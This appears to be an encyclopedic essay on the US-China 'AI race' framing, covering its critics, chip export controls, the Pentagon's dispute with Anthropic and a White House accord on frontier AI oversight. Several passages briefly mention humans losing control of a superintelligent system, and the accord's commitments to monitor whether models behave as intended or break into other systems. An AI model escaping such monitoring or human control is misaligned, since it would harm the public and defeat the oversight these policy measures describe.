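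Chinese companies faced government restrictions, though these arguments usually assumed they could do as they liked. The AI Now Institute pointed out that the Chinese government had tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and was developing data protection law. Since 2023 the government has also required companies to register many generative AI services, and assess their security, before offering them to the public.

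The examples are good evidence that companies used the race to argue against regulation, but not that the argument worked. President Biden rejected it in a July 2021 order, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The antitrust bills never became law, but American companies had many other ways to oppose them.

AI Now's complaint about public money concerned the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2021 the commission recommended raising federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also warned that concentration in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness, a warning its critics could have made too. Officials who took up this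 concern planned a shared computing service for researchers, but AI Now thought the service would probably have to rent its computers from the same large companies.

The Intercept asked in July 2019 what the United States would gain by winning the AI race. It gave the example of Tianjin, a Chinese city that planned to spend $16 billion on AI and where it would soon be hard to go anywhere unobserved. The Intercept wrote that second place in that kind of technology sounded "more than fine".

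### Doubts among security specialists

Some people who worked on national security also disliked the comparison with an arms race. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had a similar fear, but Scharre was writing about ordinary military systems and dismissed the idea of a robot uprising.

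Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, objected that nobody had defined the finish line. Countries in a missile race can count missiles, but machine learning is a collection of methods with uses ranging from recognising objects to composing music, so a country might lead in one use and trail in another. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to improve existing weapons only gradually for the foreseeable future, and recommended talks with China and Russia on AI safety and the control of nuclear weapons. A 2018 commentary in Foreign Policy said that Canada, France, Singapore and others were also competing, which fits poorly with the idea of a race between two superpowers.

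By 2026 the objection about the finish line had weakened. Companies and governments were competing over one kind of system, the large general-purpose model, and such models had become very good at finding security flaws. But a lead was still hard to define, because the United States had the best models overall, while Chinese developers had the best ones that anyone could download.

### The case for competing

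Those who wanted the United States to compete also had serious arguments. *A Candle in the Dark*, an Atlantic Council strategy paper (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), warned in its foreword that ceding leadership in AI would endanger the international order that American power supported. China was already using AI to watch its citizens, and other governments could buy the same tools. Pascal and Hwang rejected the arms race description but still called American leadership in AI "imperative".

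According to a 2018 commentary in Defense One, an agreement on restraint would also be difficult at best to verify, and no major military was likely to accept limits on such a strategic technology. An appeal for caution might therefore restrain only the countries whose researchers and journalists were free to make it.

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied Bostrom's point to countries, arguing that the United States needed a comfortable lead to have time for safety.

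Someone deciding whether to race has to compare the harm of losing with that of a catastrophe. Suppose that holding back lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raises the chance that a hostile government will dominate AI from 10% to 40%. Racing is the better choice if that government's dominance would be more than one sixth as bad as the catastrophe. But if the rival would slow down too, holding back might raise the chance of its dominance only to 15%. Racing would then make sense only if its dominance would be worse than the catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the rival would respond, which neither side can observe in advance.

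Rendall and colleagues argue against racing to build superintelligence because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the winning system. The last is the strongest reason, since it would hardly matter which country had built a system that nobody could control. They also report that China doesn't yet appear determined to race.

### What governments did

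In July 2017, China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth about $150 billion. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, so the language of rivalry came from China as well as the United States.

The American government followed with a national AI initiative in February 2019. It took its most forceful step in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in some technologies, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

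DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 gave both supporters and opponents of the controls something to cite. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits, so the controls hadn't prevented a strong Chinese model. But DeepSeek's founder had said the previous year that his main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that R1 made the controls more important. Investors seem to have worried more about Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

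The next month Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In March OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't use copyrighted work. OpenAI was now applying the China argument to a copyright dispute with authors and publishers that had little to do with national security.

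In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan removes regulations and has the government consider each state's approach to AI when awarding federal money. It also supports interpretability research, model evaluations and measures against biological threats. The administration evidently regarded some safety work as compatible with winning, or even useful for it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules in order to win.

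The administration wasn't consistent about the race. That same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that a small lead would decide the future would probably not have allowed the sales, though supporters said they would keep China dependent on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved the other way with a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

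Talk of a race also did not prevent all regulation. The Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, and California passed its safety law. In May 2026, after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Yet Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg asking in August for measures that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump still writing in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

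AI Now's claim that companies would use the race to resist regulation was correct. The stronger claim, that this would block regulation, was partly correct. There was still little federal law on AI, but the White House changed its position within weeks in response to a specific danger, software that could break into other people's computers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government that believes in a race may treat the limits a company sets on the use of its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he called moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance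 of Americans.

Hegseth set a deadline in February and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to compel its cooperation under a law meant for emergencies. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic said the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

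In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which was based on a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

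The designation penalised a company for keeping a precaution, so its effect was the opposite of a fine for unsafe conduct. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted contracts on broader terms, so the Pentagon could also use competition between the companies to put pressure on the one that refused.

But the race with China isn't the only explanation, because many governments would object to a supplier that wanted a say in how the military used its product, even without a rival power. Anthropic had called for strict chip controls and for democracies to stay ahead in AI. Its refusal suggests that a company can believe in the race and still keep some limits, at least if it can survive losing government business.

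### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei joined Trump and the leaders of other companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new official term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had summoned the leading developers to the White House in August to settle how it would regulate frontier models. Some technology executives had since suggested slowing frontier development because of the risk of losing control.

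The accord's text, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

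- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"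 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord is weak evidence of cooperation between rivals. Each company promises to supervise itself, and the text doesn't require it to show its audits to the public or to the other signatories. Google can't use the accord to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises, and the accord sets no penalty for either company if it breaks them. The regular meetings come closer to the cooperation that Askell and colleagues had recommended, though lawyers have warned that setting standards together might raise antitrust concerns. The signatories did agree that outside evaluators and boards should oversee frontier models, though not all of them had previously accepted such oversight in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded their evaluators' access within two months, but both had worked with METR before, so the accord may have had little to do with it.

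Gan points out that the accord also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, each lab gains as much from hurrying after signing as it did before. If the audits lead every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common speed limit chosen to suit the labs jointly, the chance would be 4%. The modelled labs respond to the extra safety by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. The figures are illustrative, and the model can't show how well the audits themselves would work.

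No Chinese company signed the accord, so it doesn't cover a race between nations. The clearest cooperation between the United States and China came earlier, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pascal and Hwang had hoped for this kind of understanding. Neither government had to give up much, since neither is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

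### Did the words cause the race?

A false belief about a rival can contribute to a real arms race. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American intelligence soon concluded that the gap favoured the United States, which still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces, but it had reasons to do so besides Kennedy's speeches, including the American missiles.

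The timing of events in AI counts against the simplest version of the claim. China published its plan in 2017, before most of the American race talk that critics recorded. Chinese officials were apparently responding in part to the Obama administration's AI reports of 2016 and to the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the best human players of the board game Go. Both showed what other countries could do or were planning, but neither was rhetoric about beating China. The commercial contest of 2023 also had little to do with national rivalry, since Google declared its code red because of ChatGPT and Microsoft wanted Google's customers.

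Talk of an AI race may not have grown faster than interest in AI. Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI for *Mainframes* (2020). The number of articles describing AI as a competition had risen since 2012, but their share of the total had fallen. But counting articles doesn't measure influence, since a few officials may matter more than thousands of journalists.

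Policy after 2022 fits the claim better. American officials justified the chip controls partly by the need for a large lead, and China responded by putting more money into making its own chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the controls. But American officials also had evidence that the Chinese military wanted advanced chips, and they might have restricted exports without mentioning a race.

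Superintelligence may provide a better test of the claim that race talk fulfils itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't yet bent on getting there first, American officials are describing a contest that China hasn't fully joined. If China starts such a programme, its internal documents might show whether it was reacting to American speeches, American models or the chip controls. Outsiders can't see such documents, so the claim can't yet be tested. Countries and companies would almost certainly have competed over AI whatever anyone called it, but calling it a race made some policies easier to defend, such as penalising a company for its limits on military use.
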